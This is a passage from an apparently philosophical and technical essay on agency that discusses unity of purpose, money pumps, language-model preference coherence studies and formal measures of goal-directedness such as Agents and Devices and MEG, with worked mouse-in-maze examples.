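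If you can change your habits by at most 0.5 bits at a time, going from 20% to 80% is too far for one step. But you can do it in two, because going from 20% to 50% takes about 0.32 bits and going from 50% to 80% takes about 0.28. When a telic state is out of reach, the algorithm adds an intermediate one in this way. The intermediate state resembles a subgoal, but it is a stage in learning a new habit, not a stage of the walk.

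Amir and colleagues predict that an agent with telic states would learn some tasks faster than one that only maximises rewards. In their example, a rat must visit several places in order, with a time limit for each stage, before it gets any food. They argue that an ordinary state representation would become exponentially large because it would need to record every place visited and every interval. But if a missed deadline sends the rat back to the start, a reward machine needs to store only which place comes next and how long ago the rat left the last one. A fair test of the prediction would have to include an agent that uses such a reward machine.

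An earlier version of the proposal, *States as goal-directed concepts* (2023), acknowledges that the agent builds states from actions and observations, which must then be explained instead. A telic state may also leave out information the agent needs to act. Suppose one person is a street north of the café and another is a street south, and both are equally likely to get their coffee. The goal gives no reason to distinguish their situations, even though one has to walk south and the other north.

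## Unity of purpose among several goals

Most of the agents discussed so far had one goal. Shea's guest at the buffet had two, eating and keeping his friends' good opinion, and he had to weigh them in a fairly stable way. In *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, Shea (2025) argues that such stability is part of what makes a system an agent, and that many accounts of agency leave it out.

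His argument starts from the idea that instrumentalists attribute goals to explain a pattern in behaviour, so the behaviour must have one. If the guest kept filling his plate and then putting the food back, "he wants to eat" would predict his behaviour no better than "he wants to look restrained", and an instrumentalist would have little reason to attribute either goal. Shea finds the same requirement in biology, where researchers make sense of an organism's evolved traits by treating it as a rational agent.

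Realism has no such requirement. An internal state representing food could guide the guest at noon, and another representing his reputation could guide him five minutes later. Both would still count as real goals under realism, even though he would probably achieve neither.

Shea accepts that more sophisticated planning mechanisms bring some coherence. But he thinks the risk of self-undermining behaviour also grows as the mechanisms become more complex, and he points out that people, who have very complex ones, are often incoherent. He concludes that a realist should count mechanisms for coherence as a further dimension of agency, along which a system can be more or less of an agent. He deliberately keeps the notion of coherence loose.

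In Dung's account, the planning dimension measures how well a system can make interdependent decisions to achieve a goal, but none of the five dimensions measures whether the system pursues one goal without undermining its others.

### Food in the morning, status in the evening

Suppose an agent values food and status, and starts with 10 units of status and no food. Every morning it trades 2 units of status for 1 unit of food, and every evening it trades the food back for 1 unit of status.

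| | Food | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the day | 0 | 10 |
| After the morning trade | 1 | 8 |
| After the evening trade | 0 | 9 |

The agent loses 1 unit of status a day. After nine days it has 1 unit left, which is too little for the next morning's trade, and it has never eaten anything. It may plan each trade perfectly, finding the nearest seller and the quickest route. If it improved enough to complete two rounds a day, it would lose status twice as fast.

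A single utility function would prevent this. Let the agent's utility be

U = w × food + status,

where w is the number of units of status that a unit of food is worth to it. The agent gains from the morning trade only if w is greater than 2, and from the evening trade only if w is less than 1. With w = 3 it buys the food and keeps it, with w = 0.5 it never buys any, and with w = 1.5 it refuses both trades. No fixed w leads it to make both.

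More complicated utility functions give the same protection. If the agent gains from both trades, then

U(0, 10) < U(1, 8) < U(0, 9),

with food listed first. But an agent that values status must prefer 10 units to 9 when it has no food either way, so no function fits.

People seldom have an exact exchange rate between their goals, and Bratman's later work describes a looser mechanism. As Millgram explains it in *Segmented Agency* (2013), people adopt policies about how much weight to give different considerations when they decide. A hiring committee, for instance, might agree to give a candidate's research area a lot of weight and to ignore rank. A policy can also rank one consideration above another regardless of the amounts, which no set of weights can represent. An agent with the policy "food always comes first" would make the morning trade and refuse the evening one.

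Millgram sees a difficulty with such policies. A person's judgments about what is valuable rarely determine one exact policy, so she has to pick one. If she picked it only because she needed some policy, it is unclear why she should treat it as a source of her own reasons. For our agent, the question would be why a unit of food is worth 1.5 units of status and not 1.4. Either number would stop the losses, so the difficulty is more about the policy's authority than its usefulness.

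### Money pumps

Anyone who takes the other side of both trades gains a unit of status from the agent every day. Economists and philosophers call this a *money pump*. In the classic example, an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a small fee for each swap, so it keeps returning to the option it started with and has less money each time.

Some writers infer that a capable agent should end up with a single utility function, whatever it started with. They argue that an agent that keeps losing to money pumps has a reason to change its preferences, and that the preferences safe from every money pump are supposed to be those that satisfy axioms like von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

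The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected in 2018 that we learn little from knowing that an agent has a utility function, because any behaviour maximises some utility function over complete histories. Our agent might most prefer histories in which it makes these two trades every day, and it would then lose nothing it wanted. The money pump counts against the agent only if we already know that it cares about how much food and status it has.

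The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that the inference also fails for agents that do care about such things. He challenges completeness, the axiom that for any two options an agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Suppose an agent has no exchange rate between food and status. It prefers one bundle to another only if the first has more of one good and no less of the other. It has no preference between 10 units of status alone and a bundle of 1 unit of food and 8 of status. It isn't indifferent either, because an indifferent agent would prefer the status if offered 11 units instead of 10, and this agent would still have no preference.

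This agent might well make both trades, because neither leaves it with something it likes less than what it had just before. By evening it would have 9 units of status, which it likes less than the 10 it started with. Thornley points out that the agent can avoid this pump, without deciding how food compares with status, by never choosing an option worse than one it turned down earlier. It turned down 10 units of status in the morning, so in the evening it refuses to trade its food for 9.

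One reply is that the rule wrongly makes the agent's choices depend on the past. Two agents might each hold 1 unit of food and 8 of status and face the same offer, but only the one that used to have 10 units of status would have to refuse. In his 2022 book on money pumps, Johan Gustafsson defends the principle that only the outcomes an agent can still reach should matter to its choice. This principle is more plausible for an agent that decides everything afresh than for one that forms intentions, since an agent that acts on an earlier decision to do its tax return on Monday is also letting the past settle what it does now.

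John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in 2023 that agents with incomplete preferences can miss gains even if nobody can exploit them. Suppose an agent with no exchange rate between food and status is offered 3 units of food for 1 of status on Monday, and 3 units of status for 1 of food on Tuesday. It may turn down both offers, although accepting both would have given it 2 more units of each. If it expects many such offers, it would do better to settle on a rate in advance. This is a good reason for an agent to fill some of the gaps in its preferences, but it depends on which offers come along, and it doesn't show that the agent must fill every gap.

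Thornley's rule is a mechanism for coherence in Shea's sense, because it stops the agent from undoing what it did earlier. If the rule is acceptable, an agent can have unity of purpose without a utility function.

### Lives in segments

Millgram proposes that human agency is *segmented*. People specialise intensely in one way of life, then move on to another and specialise again, a strategy he calls *serial hyperspecialization*. A woman might be a competitive gymnast until she is twenty and then become a surgeon. Her goals fit together within each period, but what counted as a good reason in gymnastics may not be a reason at all in surgery. Millgram rejects the usual assumption that agents are mostly unified and ought to be. Unity looks compulsory because philosophers tend to contrast unified agents with fragmented ones, whose lives are a mess.

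Bratman's account fits such a life badly. On his account, a person's policies about what counts as a reason hold her life together over time and largely make her who she is. Millgram argues that she could then never properly face up to being completely wrong about what matters, because her old policies would be her only standards for choosing new ones.

Shea's requirement allows a complete change of goals, as long as the agent doesn't keep changing back. The gymnast who becomes a surgeon therefore isn't much of a problem for Shea, because her work as a surgeon doesn't undo what she achieved as a gymnast. The agent that trades food for status also lives in segments, each half a day long, but it fails the requirement because each segment destroys what the previous one was meant to achieve. Millgram's argument is a stronger objection to accounts that require the same values across a whole life.

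### The mind as a club

Another proposal is that an agent's goals come from the motives of its parts. *Desire homuncularism*, a talk abstract that builds on late work by Dennett and on the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, compares an agent of this kind to a volunteer club. The club's goals depend on what its members want, so they change when members join or leave, whereas a company still aims at profit after it replaces an employee.

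A club's goals come from the *Pareto frontier* of its members' motives, which contains the options where no alternative would be better for one member without being worse for another. If some members of a walking club like long walks and others like birds, the club may choose long walks through marshes. If the birdwatchers leave, it may stop going to marshes.

We can treat our trading agent as a club with two members, one that wants food and one that wants status. Ending the day with 9 units of status is off the Pareto frontier, because keeping all 10 would have been better for one member and no worse for the other. But a bundle of 10 units of status and a bundle of 1 unit of food and 8 of status can both be on the frontier. Staying on the frontier would therefore prevent the daily loss of a unit of status, but it wouldn't determine which bundle the agent should choose.

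The abstract also claims that goals with this structure are harder to fake. Someone could satisfy a company's profit motive by changing numbers in a spreadsheet, but to deceive a club they would have to deceive every member. This may show only that several independent checks are better than one. A company's accounts would also be harder to fake if it employed five sets of auditors who cared nothing for profit.

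Coherent parts don't guarantee a coherent whole, either. Suppose three members of the walking club rank three destinations as follows:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Hills | Marsh | Coast |
| Ben | Marsh | Coast | Hills |
| Cara | Coast | Hills | Marsh |

Two of the three members prefer the hills to the marsh, two prefer the marsh to the coast, and two prefer the coast to the hills. If the club votes on each change of plan and pays a fee for each one, it becomes a money pump, even though each member's preferences are consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet analysed this paradox in the eighteenth century.

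### Do language models have coherent preferences?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that language models' preferences conflict less than we might expect, given that the models learn from text by millions of people with conflicting values. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked which state of the world the model would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders and required the model to answer "A" or "B".

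They then fitted a utility function that allows for noise. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)],

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. The function predicted choices better in larger models. The chance that three randomly chosen outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1% in the largest ones, and Mazeika and colleagues could also estimate the utilities from the models' internal activity.

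"Utility Engineering" derives exchange rates between goods by fitting a curve to the utility of different quantities of each good. GPT-4o's answers implied that about ten lives in the United States were worth one in Japan, though the model may deny this preference when asked directly. GPT-4o also discounts future money roughly hyperbolically, the pattern that leads people to put off unpleasant tasks, so consistent choices at one time don't guarantee consistent choices later.

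The rankings stayed much the same when Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into other languages, changed the labels, varied the phrasing or put long software logs before the questions. However, the model had to choose which state of the world it would prefer, without being told that choosing one group meant letting the other die. A model could therefore answer as if it were choosing the more welcome piece of news. When a critic reran part of the test with both consequences spelled out, GPT-4o's exchange rate fell from about six American lives per Japanese life to fewer than two, although the order of the countries he reported stayed the same.

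A model's exchange rates can also change with the task it is doing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models, either with no context or while the model was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Across 50 outcomes, the models kept the broad order of different kinds of outcome, but the median change in exchange rates was a factor of 2.47. A change that large would be enough to ruin our trading agent. If food were worth 2.2 units of status in one context, it would be worth 2.2 / 2.47, or about 0.89, in the other, and the agent would make both trades.

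Some of this variation may reflect the model's predictions about what a Reddit post or a school essay would contain, in which case it is closer to playing different roles than to changing preferences. But more capable models still showed it. In a related test on preferences among countries, the smallest model changed least between contexts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed most.

### One ordering or several

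A model that sometimes makes inconsistent choices might have a single ranking of the options and apply it unreliably, or it might have several rankings. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested the first explanation on seven models with freely available weights. If a model has one ranking with independent noise, and it chooses A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 70% of the time. All seven models broke this rule more than such noise could explain, even when the wording and order of the options stayed fixed.

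In one task, for example, a runaway car had to hit one of two people. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues fitted a model that picks one of several rankings at random and applies it with some noise. This model often predicted the choices better than a single ranking did. They call this a "parliament of thoughts", but say they are describing the behaviour and not a mechanism inside the language model.

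Their results don't always point to competing purposes. Several models also needed more than one ranking to compare the populations of American cities, where the rankings look more like different estimates than different values. And in 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fitted mixture put almost all its weight on one ranking, so the idea of a parliament doesn't explain the inconsistencies in those cases.

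This result differs from the earlier one partly because the methods differ. Mazeika and colleagues counted preference cycles, which were rare in the largest models, but the rule about percentages can fail even when there are no cycles. A single utility function may therefore predict most of a model's choices and still give a wrong description of how the model makes them.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) also found inconsistencies in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, which tested six models' estimates of how much a described person would pay for flights, apartments and hotels. If a model estimates that the person would pay $300 for one flight and $250 for another, it should also estimate that they would pay $50 to switch to the better one. The models' answers differed from this by large amounts. But the models were judging someone else's preferences, so the results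 show that a model can be an unreliable adviser, not that its own goals conflict.

### From preferences to purposes

Even perfectly coherent answers would establish unity of purpose only if the preferences they express guided the model's actions. Mazeika and colleagues report that the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time when answering open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. These answers are still statements about what the models would do, so they don't show whether the preferences guide their actions.

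In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues work from decisions instead. They ask a model how likely it thinks various possibilities are and what it would decide, then calculate which costs would make those decisions best. According to *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), they found only moderate internal coherence.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for what they say they prefer. They fitted a utility function to each of seven models' choices, and these functions predicted new choices with 94.4% accuracy on average. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations. Zhou and Ackerman told them in each prompt that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the piece won a competition. The outcome was either high or low in the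 model's ranking of outcomes. Judges compared a piece written for a high-ranked outcome with one written for a low-ranked outcome, without knowing which was which.

The pieces written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, because when the prompt urged them to make an effort, their work won 76.8% of the time against work written without the urging. They also took the sponsor's plans into account, since their writing got worse when the money would go to a harmful cause. In these tasks, the models had a coherent ranking of outcomes but did nothing detectable to bring about the ones they ranked highest, though their preferences might show up in other behaviour, such as the advice they give.

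## Goal-directedness as predictability from a goal

If a consistent ranking of outcomes doesn't show that a system pursues them, we could instead measure how well a goal predicts what the system does. This would turn the intentional stance into something we can calculate. Finding a utility function that the behaviour maximises isn't enough, because, as we saw with money pumps, there always is one.

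### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

Suppose a mouse enters the maze, turns round three times and goes to sleep. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, gives a recipe for a utility function that makes this the best thing the mouse could have done:

U(h, a) = 1 if the mouse's policy takes action a after history h, and 0 if it doesn't.

The mouse gets a utility of 1 at every step, and no other behaviour could get more. The same method works for the twitching creature in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, and for an agent that does nothing, an example in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). If the mouse decides by tossing coins, we can give every outcome the same utility, so that no action is a mistake. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) points out that this constant utility function avoids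 false predictions only because it yields no real ones.

So maximising a utility function can't distinguish a mouse that is after cheese from one that isn't. Dennett's reply about the lectern applies here too, because we wrote Shah's utility function by copying down the behaviour. A formal definition has to include this reply, either by restricting the candidate utility functions or by making complicated ones less credible. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2015) takes the second approach. It multiplies how well a utility function explains a system by the function's prior probability, which is low for complicated functions such as those tailored to the system.

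### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour. A *device* hypothesis is a rule that gives an output for each input, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right". An *agent* hypothesis consists of a utility function and an error rate ε. Under this hypothesis, the system picks the best action for that utility function with probability 1 − ε, and some other action with probability ε.

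There are many hypotheses of each kind, so Orseau and colleagues average their predictions, giving more weight to those that were more plausible beforehand. If agents and devices are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D),

where A is the average probability that the agent hypotheses gave to the observed behaviour, and D is the same for the device hypotheses.

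We can apply this to our mouse. Suppose we watch ten runs, five with the cheese on each side, and the mouse goes the right way four times out of five on each side. If it wants the cheese, the probability of these eight correct turns and two mistakes is (1 − ε)⁸ε². The average of this over all error rates from 0 to 1 is 1/495. A device hypothesis has to specify separately how often the mouse turns left when the smell is on the left and when it is on the right. The record for each side then has an average probability of 1/30, which makes 1/900 for both. The probability that the mouse is an agent is

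(1/495) / (1/495 + 1/900) ≈ 0.65.

The goal does better because it uses one number for both sides, while the device needs two. After a hundred runs with the same success rate, the probability rises to about 0.84.

The advantage is much larger for a system that handles many situations. AlphaGo contains a neural network that can play Go well without looking ahead. "It wants to win at Go" is a much shorter description of this network than the huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers needed to describe it as a device. A falling stone is the opposite case, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat in between, since "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

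They tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were the only candidate goals. A device could react only to the cell in front of it and to its own last move, which gives 24 situations and 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible fixed rules. The table shows how surprising the triangle's moves were under each kind of explanation, measured as the negative natural logarithm of their probability. Lower is better, and a difference of 1 means the probabilities differ by a factor of about 2.7.

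| What the triangle did | Surprise if a device | Surprise if an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

One triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, and its moves were over 900 times more probable for an agent than for a device. Even the slow route to the blue balloon looked like an agent's, because reaching that balloon at all is hard. A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device, although we might describe it as wanting to avoid walls.

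For the triangle that changed direction, Orseau and colleagues used a version of the agent hypothesis that allows occasional changes of goal. Without that allowance, the surprise under the agent hypothesis was 92.1, and the device hypothesis would have fit better. A system can therefore change goals and still be classified as an agent, but each change weakens the evidence that it is one.

The last row shows a weakness of the formula, which has to divide all the probability between agents and devices. It gave "device" 92%, even though guessing each of the four directions with equal probability would have had a lower surprise (100 × ln 4 = 138.6) than either explanation.

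The results also depend on which hypotheses we allow and how plausible we find them beforehand. Orseau and colleagues accept this and regard agency as relative to an observer. The most general version of their method allows every computable goal or device and gives each a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the length of its description in bits. This addresses the problem of Shah's utility function, which contains the whole policy and is therefore about as long as the matching device, so the two get similar weights.

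It creates another problem, however, because one possible device is a program that contains a planner and a goal. Describing an agent as a device then adds only the length of the planner to the description, however long we watch. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices that take a long time to run. But agents are not penalised for the time they spend planning, so everything may look like an agent. To compensate, we could give goals a lower weight, such as 2^(−2ℓ). The factor of 2 in the exponent is only an example, and a different factor could reclassify a borderline device as an agent.

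### The mouse as a causal model

MacDermott and colleagues' measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), compares predictions from a goal with random guesses instead of with predictions from a device. To exclude tailor-made goals, they define utilities over the effects of a system's actions, not the actions themselves. This requires a causal model.

A *causal Bayesian network* is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, and with no loops. It also gives the probability of each variable's values, given its direct causes. The mouse's network has three variables: S is the side the cheese is on, D is the direction the mouse takes, and T is whether it gets the cheese. There is an arrow from S to D, because the mouse can smell the cheese, and arrows from both S and D to T. The probability of a whole run is

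P(S, D, T) = P(S) × P(D | S) × P(T | S, D).

A causal network also lets us calculate what happens if we interfere. If we see our mouse go left, the probability that it will get the cheese is 0.8, because it usually goes left when the cheese is there. If we pick the mouse up and put it in the left arm, the probability is only 0.5, because our choice of arm didn't depend on the smell. To calculate this, we remove P(D | S) from the product, set D to "left" and leave everything else unchanged.

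A *causal influence diagram* is a causal network that labels some variables as decisions and others as utilities. It doesn't specify the decisions' probabilities, which depend on the agent's policy. To test whether the mouse's goal is to get the cheese, we treat D as a decision and add a utility U to represent this hypothesized goal. U depends on T and has the same values as before, +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.

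### Calculating the score

To predict how a mouse with this goal would behave, MacDermott and colleagues allow for every level of competence. If they assumed that the mouse always took the best action, a single mistake would refute the hypothesis. For each expected utility that a mouse could attain, here anything from −1 to +1, they take the most random policy that attains it, meaning the one with the highest *entropy*. They thus assume nothing about the mouse except its goal and how well it does.

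For example, a mouse has an expected utility of 0.6 if it finds the cheese 80% of the time whichever side it is on, or if it always finds the cheese when it is on the left and 60% of the time when it is on the right. The first policy has an entropy of 0.50 and the second 0.34, so MEG uses the first.

For a single decision, the most random policies all have the form

π(d | s) = exp(β × E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β × E[U | d′, s]),

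where E[U | d, s] is the expected utility of action d in situation s, and the sum is over all the available actions d′. The number β is the *rationality parameter*. When β is 0, the mouse chooses at random. As β grows, the mouse takes the best action more and more reliably, and when β is negative, it favours the worst one. With β = ln 2, the exponential is 2 for going to the cheese and 1/2 for going the other way, so the mouse goes to the cheese with probability 2/2.5 = 0.8.

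The score measures how much better the best of these policies predicts the mouse than a uniform guess does:

MEG = max over β of E[ln π(d | s) − ln(1/n)],

where n is the number of available actions and E is the average over what the mouse really does. If there are several decisions, we add up their terms. For the mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction has an average logarithm of 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A uniform guess has ln(1/2) = −0.69. The score is therefore −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69.

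We can read these numbers as amounts of evidence. If the mouse finds the cheese in eight runs out of ten, its record is about 7 times as probable under the 80% policy as under coin tossing. If it finds the cheese in all ten, its record is 1,024 times as probable under the optimal policy as under coin tossing.

MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score doesn't change if we add a constant to the utility or multiply it by any number except 0. With a utility of 10 for cheese and 0 for no cheese, the score is still 0.19. A simpler method that always set β to 1 would not have this property. For the mouse that always finds the cheese, the average logarithm would be −0.13 with utilities of ±1 and −0.018 with utilities of ±2, even though the mouse's behavior is the same.

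They also prove that the score is never below 0, which is what a completely random policy gets. The maximum score is the sum of ln n over all decisions, where n is the number of options at each decision, and a policy gets it if it is the only optimal one. A maze with two left-or-right choices has a maximum of 1.39, compared with 0.69 for a maze with one, so we can't directly compare scores from tasks of different sizes.

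Their remaining proposition is that a system scores 0 for any utility that its decisions can't affect. Every policy then has the same expected utility, so the most random policy is the uniform guess.

### A mouse that avoids the cheese

We can multiply the utility by any nonzero number, including −1, so a mouse that goes away from the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19 for the goal of getting the cheese, with β = −ln 2. A mouse that never gets the cheese scores 0.69 for the same goal.

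MacDermott and colleagues defend this result by saying that the score measures how unlikely the mouse's performance is to be an accident, and a mouse that misses the cheese every time isn't missing it by accident. They add that we could make the score negative whenever the mouse does worse than chance, so the mouse in our example would score −0.19 for the goal of getting the cheese. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a measure that is negative in such cases.

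A minus sign shows that the mouse does worse than chance, but not why. The mouse might want to avoid the cheese, or it might want the cheese but reliably do the opposite of what it wants. Both hypotheses lead to the same predictions, and we can't choose between them by simplicity either. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) proves that reversing both an agent's goal and the way it acts on its goals gives a description of about the same complexity. The method of Orseau and colleagues can't distinguish the two hypotheses for our mouse, because the hypothesis that it wants to avoid the cheese, averaged over all error rates, also gives its ten runs a probability of 1/495. To rule out the second hypothesis, we have to assume that agents tend to do what promotes their goals, which we can't establish from the mouse's behaviour.

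### When the goal is unknown

If we don't know which utility function to test, MEG takes the highest score over a class of utility functions, such as all those that depend on a chosen set of *target variables*. If the only target variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are three functions to try, because the mouse can like getting the cheese, dislike it or not care.

The goal-directedness score depends heavily on the choice of target. A mouse that always turns left scores 0 when the target is the cheese, because it finds the cheese half the time, but 0.69 when the target is its final position. For a goal-conditioned delivery robot, the targets have to include the instruction as well as the destination, or the robot will seem to visit rooms at random.

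If the targets include the system's own actions, the triviality objection applies again. Every deterministic policy then gets the highest possible score, because some utility function rewards exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would tell us little. Leaving out the actions doesn't always solve the problem, since their effects may reveal them. For instance, if we know where the mouse ended up, we know which way it turned.

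To find β in a Markov decision process, their algorithm compares the agent's expected utility with that of the model policy. It raises β if the agent does better and lowers it if the agent does worse. Our mouse has an expected utility of 0.6 and a random mouse has 0, so β rises from 0 until it reaches ln 2, where the model also has 0.6. If the utility function is unknown, the algorithm represents it with a neural network and adjusts the network along with β. This search may not find the best utility function, so the measured goal-directedness may be too low. The researcher also has to be able to try other policies in the environment, so a recording of the agent isn't enough.

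MacDermott and colleagues ran experiments in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner without stepping on the cliff along the top row. It gets a reward of 10 on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else. With probability 0.3, wind also pushes it one square up.

The first experiment used agents that moved at random with probability ε and otherwise took the best action. With ε at 0.1, the score was 2.4 for the real reward function and 26.1 for the best reward function the algorithm could find. With ε at 0.5, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9, and with ε at 0.9 both were below 0.1.

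They then tested optimal policies while making the goal region larger:

| Goal squares | Score for the real reward | Score for the best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the real reward mostly falls as the task gets easier, because when more policies do well, doing well is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. The other score stays high because the policy heads for the nearest goal squares, and a reward for those squares alone predicts its behaviour better than the real reward does. In the first row, the algorithm did worse than the real reward function. If its neural network could represent that function, the search must have stopped too early.

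With a single goal square, the optimal policy scored 37.8, but the agent with ε at 0.1 scored 2.4. Part of this drop probably occurs because MEG's model assumes that mistakes are less likely when they lose more utility, whereas an agent that sometimes moves at random makes large and small mistakes equally often. Suppose an agent makes the wrong choice 10% of the time, whether the mistake loses 1 unit of utility or 10. If it faces both kinds of choice equally often, the best-fitting β is about 0.26, which predicts mistakes in 43% of the choices where 1 unit is at stake and 7% of those where 10 are. A low score may therefore mean that the agent's mistakes don't fit the model, rather than that it lacks the goal.

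Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a measure that doesn't require specifying a goal. They take the probability of getting a given policy by choosing a reward function at random and finding a good policy for it. They then divide this by the probability of getting the same policy by choosing among all policies at random. Our mouse has four deterministic policies: go to the cheese, go away from it, always go left and always go right. If we pick one at random, each has a probability of 1/4. If we instead pick a random reward that depends only on getting the cheese, going to the cheese is the best policy half the time, and going away from it is best the other half. These two policies score (1/2)/(1/4) = 2, and the other two score 0.

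Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 small environments and trained a classifier to distinguish policies that were optimal for some reward from random ones. The most useful feature was whether a policy stayed in the same state. Policies that reached more states tended to get higher scores, so the classifier could underrate an agent whose goal is to stay where it is, such as a guard at a door.

### Mazes without cheese

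*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. Several of its objections to MEG are variations on the mouse-in-the-maze example.

In one variation, the maze contains no cheese. Every route is equally good for getting cheese, so Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the mouse counts as pursuing cheese whatever it does. But the mouse can't affect whether it gets cheese, so by MacDermott and colleagues' proposition the mouse scores 0. Rajcic and Søgaard answer that 0 is also the highest possible score in this maze, which makes all behaviours equally goal-directed. That is true, but the behaviours are equal because none provides evidence of the goal.

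A related case is harder for MEG. Suppose the experimenter sprays the smell of cheese at the end of one arm, and the mouse runs there every time. We would say the mouse is trying to get cheese, yet it still scores 0 for getting cheese, because MEG calculates expected utilities from how the maze really works, while the mouse is acting on a false belief.

Rajcic and Søgaard also replace the mouse with a stone. The stone can't move, so its random behaviour is the same as its best behaviour. They accept that the proposition may already deal with this case, and it does, because the stone can't affect whether it reaches the cheese. We can still get a misleading score if we model the stone as able to go left, go right or stay. It always stays. The hypothesis that it is avoiding the cheese predicts this with probability 1/2, while a uniform guess gives 1/3, so the stone scores ln 1.5, or about 0.41.

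In a third maze, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls in whichever way it goes. If only ending up in the black hole matters, both directions have the same expected utility, so the formula gives each a probability of 1/2 whatever β is, and the score is 0. The mouse can score higher only if the utility also depends on the route, which would be a different goal. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that the proposition covers this case, because we could model the two routes as different states with the same utility, but the score of 0 follows from the formula without the proposition.

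A more practical objection is that a causal Bayesian network can't contain loops. If two mice smell the same cheese and watch each other while they decide where to go, each mouse's decision affects the other's, which creates a loop in the diagram. We can remove the loop by dividing time into steps and letting each mouse respond to the other's previous move. We can then measure one mouse's goal-directedness while treating the other's policy as part of the maze.

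But this works badly if the mice try to outwit each other. If the first mouse walks away from the cheese as a bluff, the second has to work out whether it is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell, and the first may take that into account. Game-theoretic methods can handle such reasoning, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The proposition doesn't help here, because both mice can affect who gets the cheese. The objection therefore shows that we can't calculate MEG reliably in every case, but not that the definition is wrong.

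### Cheese, hunger or warmth

The most serious objection concerns how specifically we describe the goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It might want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that we generally can't tell whether a system is pursuing a goal or a more specific version of it unless we have already defined the goals precisely. The proposition doesn't help either, because the mouse can affect all these outcomes.

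MacDermott and colleagues prove that if the mouse's choices affect its hunger only through whether it gets the cheese, the mouse must score at least as high for getting the cheese as for ending its hunger. In our maze the scores are equal. Even if cheese ends the mouse's hunger only 90% of the time, a utility for ending hunger just rescales the utility for cheese, so the mouse scores 0.19 for both. The theorem lets us find evidence of goal-directedness without following the mouse far into the future, but the mouse's behavior in this maze can't show which of the two it wants.

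MEG can give a higher score to another reward than to the one that produced the policy. In CliffWorld with four goal squares, the policy was optimal for a reward that counted all four equally. MEG gave that reward a score of 18.9 and gave 35.4 to a reward that favoured the nearest squares, because the second reward predicted the behaviour better.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure like MEG shows only how well a formal model fits a system. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that the measure makes the interpretation explicit by specifying the goals being compared. The paper also accepts that a high score shows only that some goal fits the behaviour, not that the goal is the agent's own. The mouse's score is a fact about its behaviour, but only once we have chosen the environment, the actions and the target variables. MacDermott and colleagues agree that a low score may mean only that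 we have left out the variable relevant to the system's goal.

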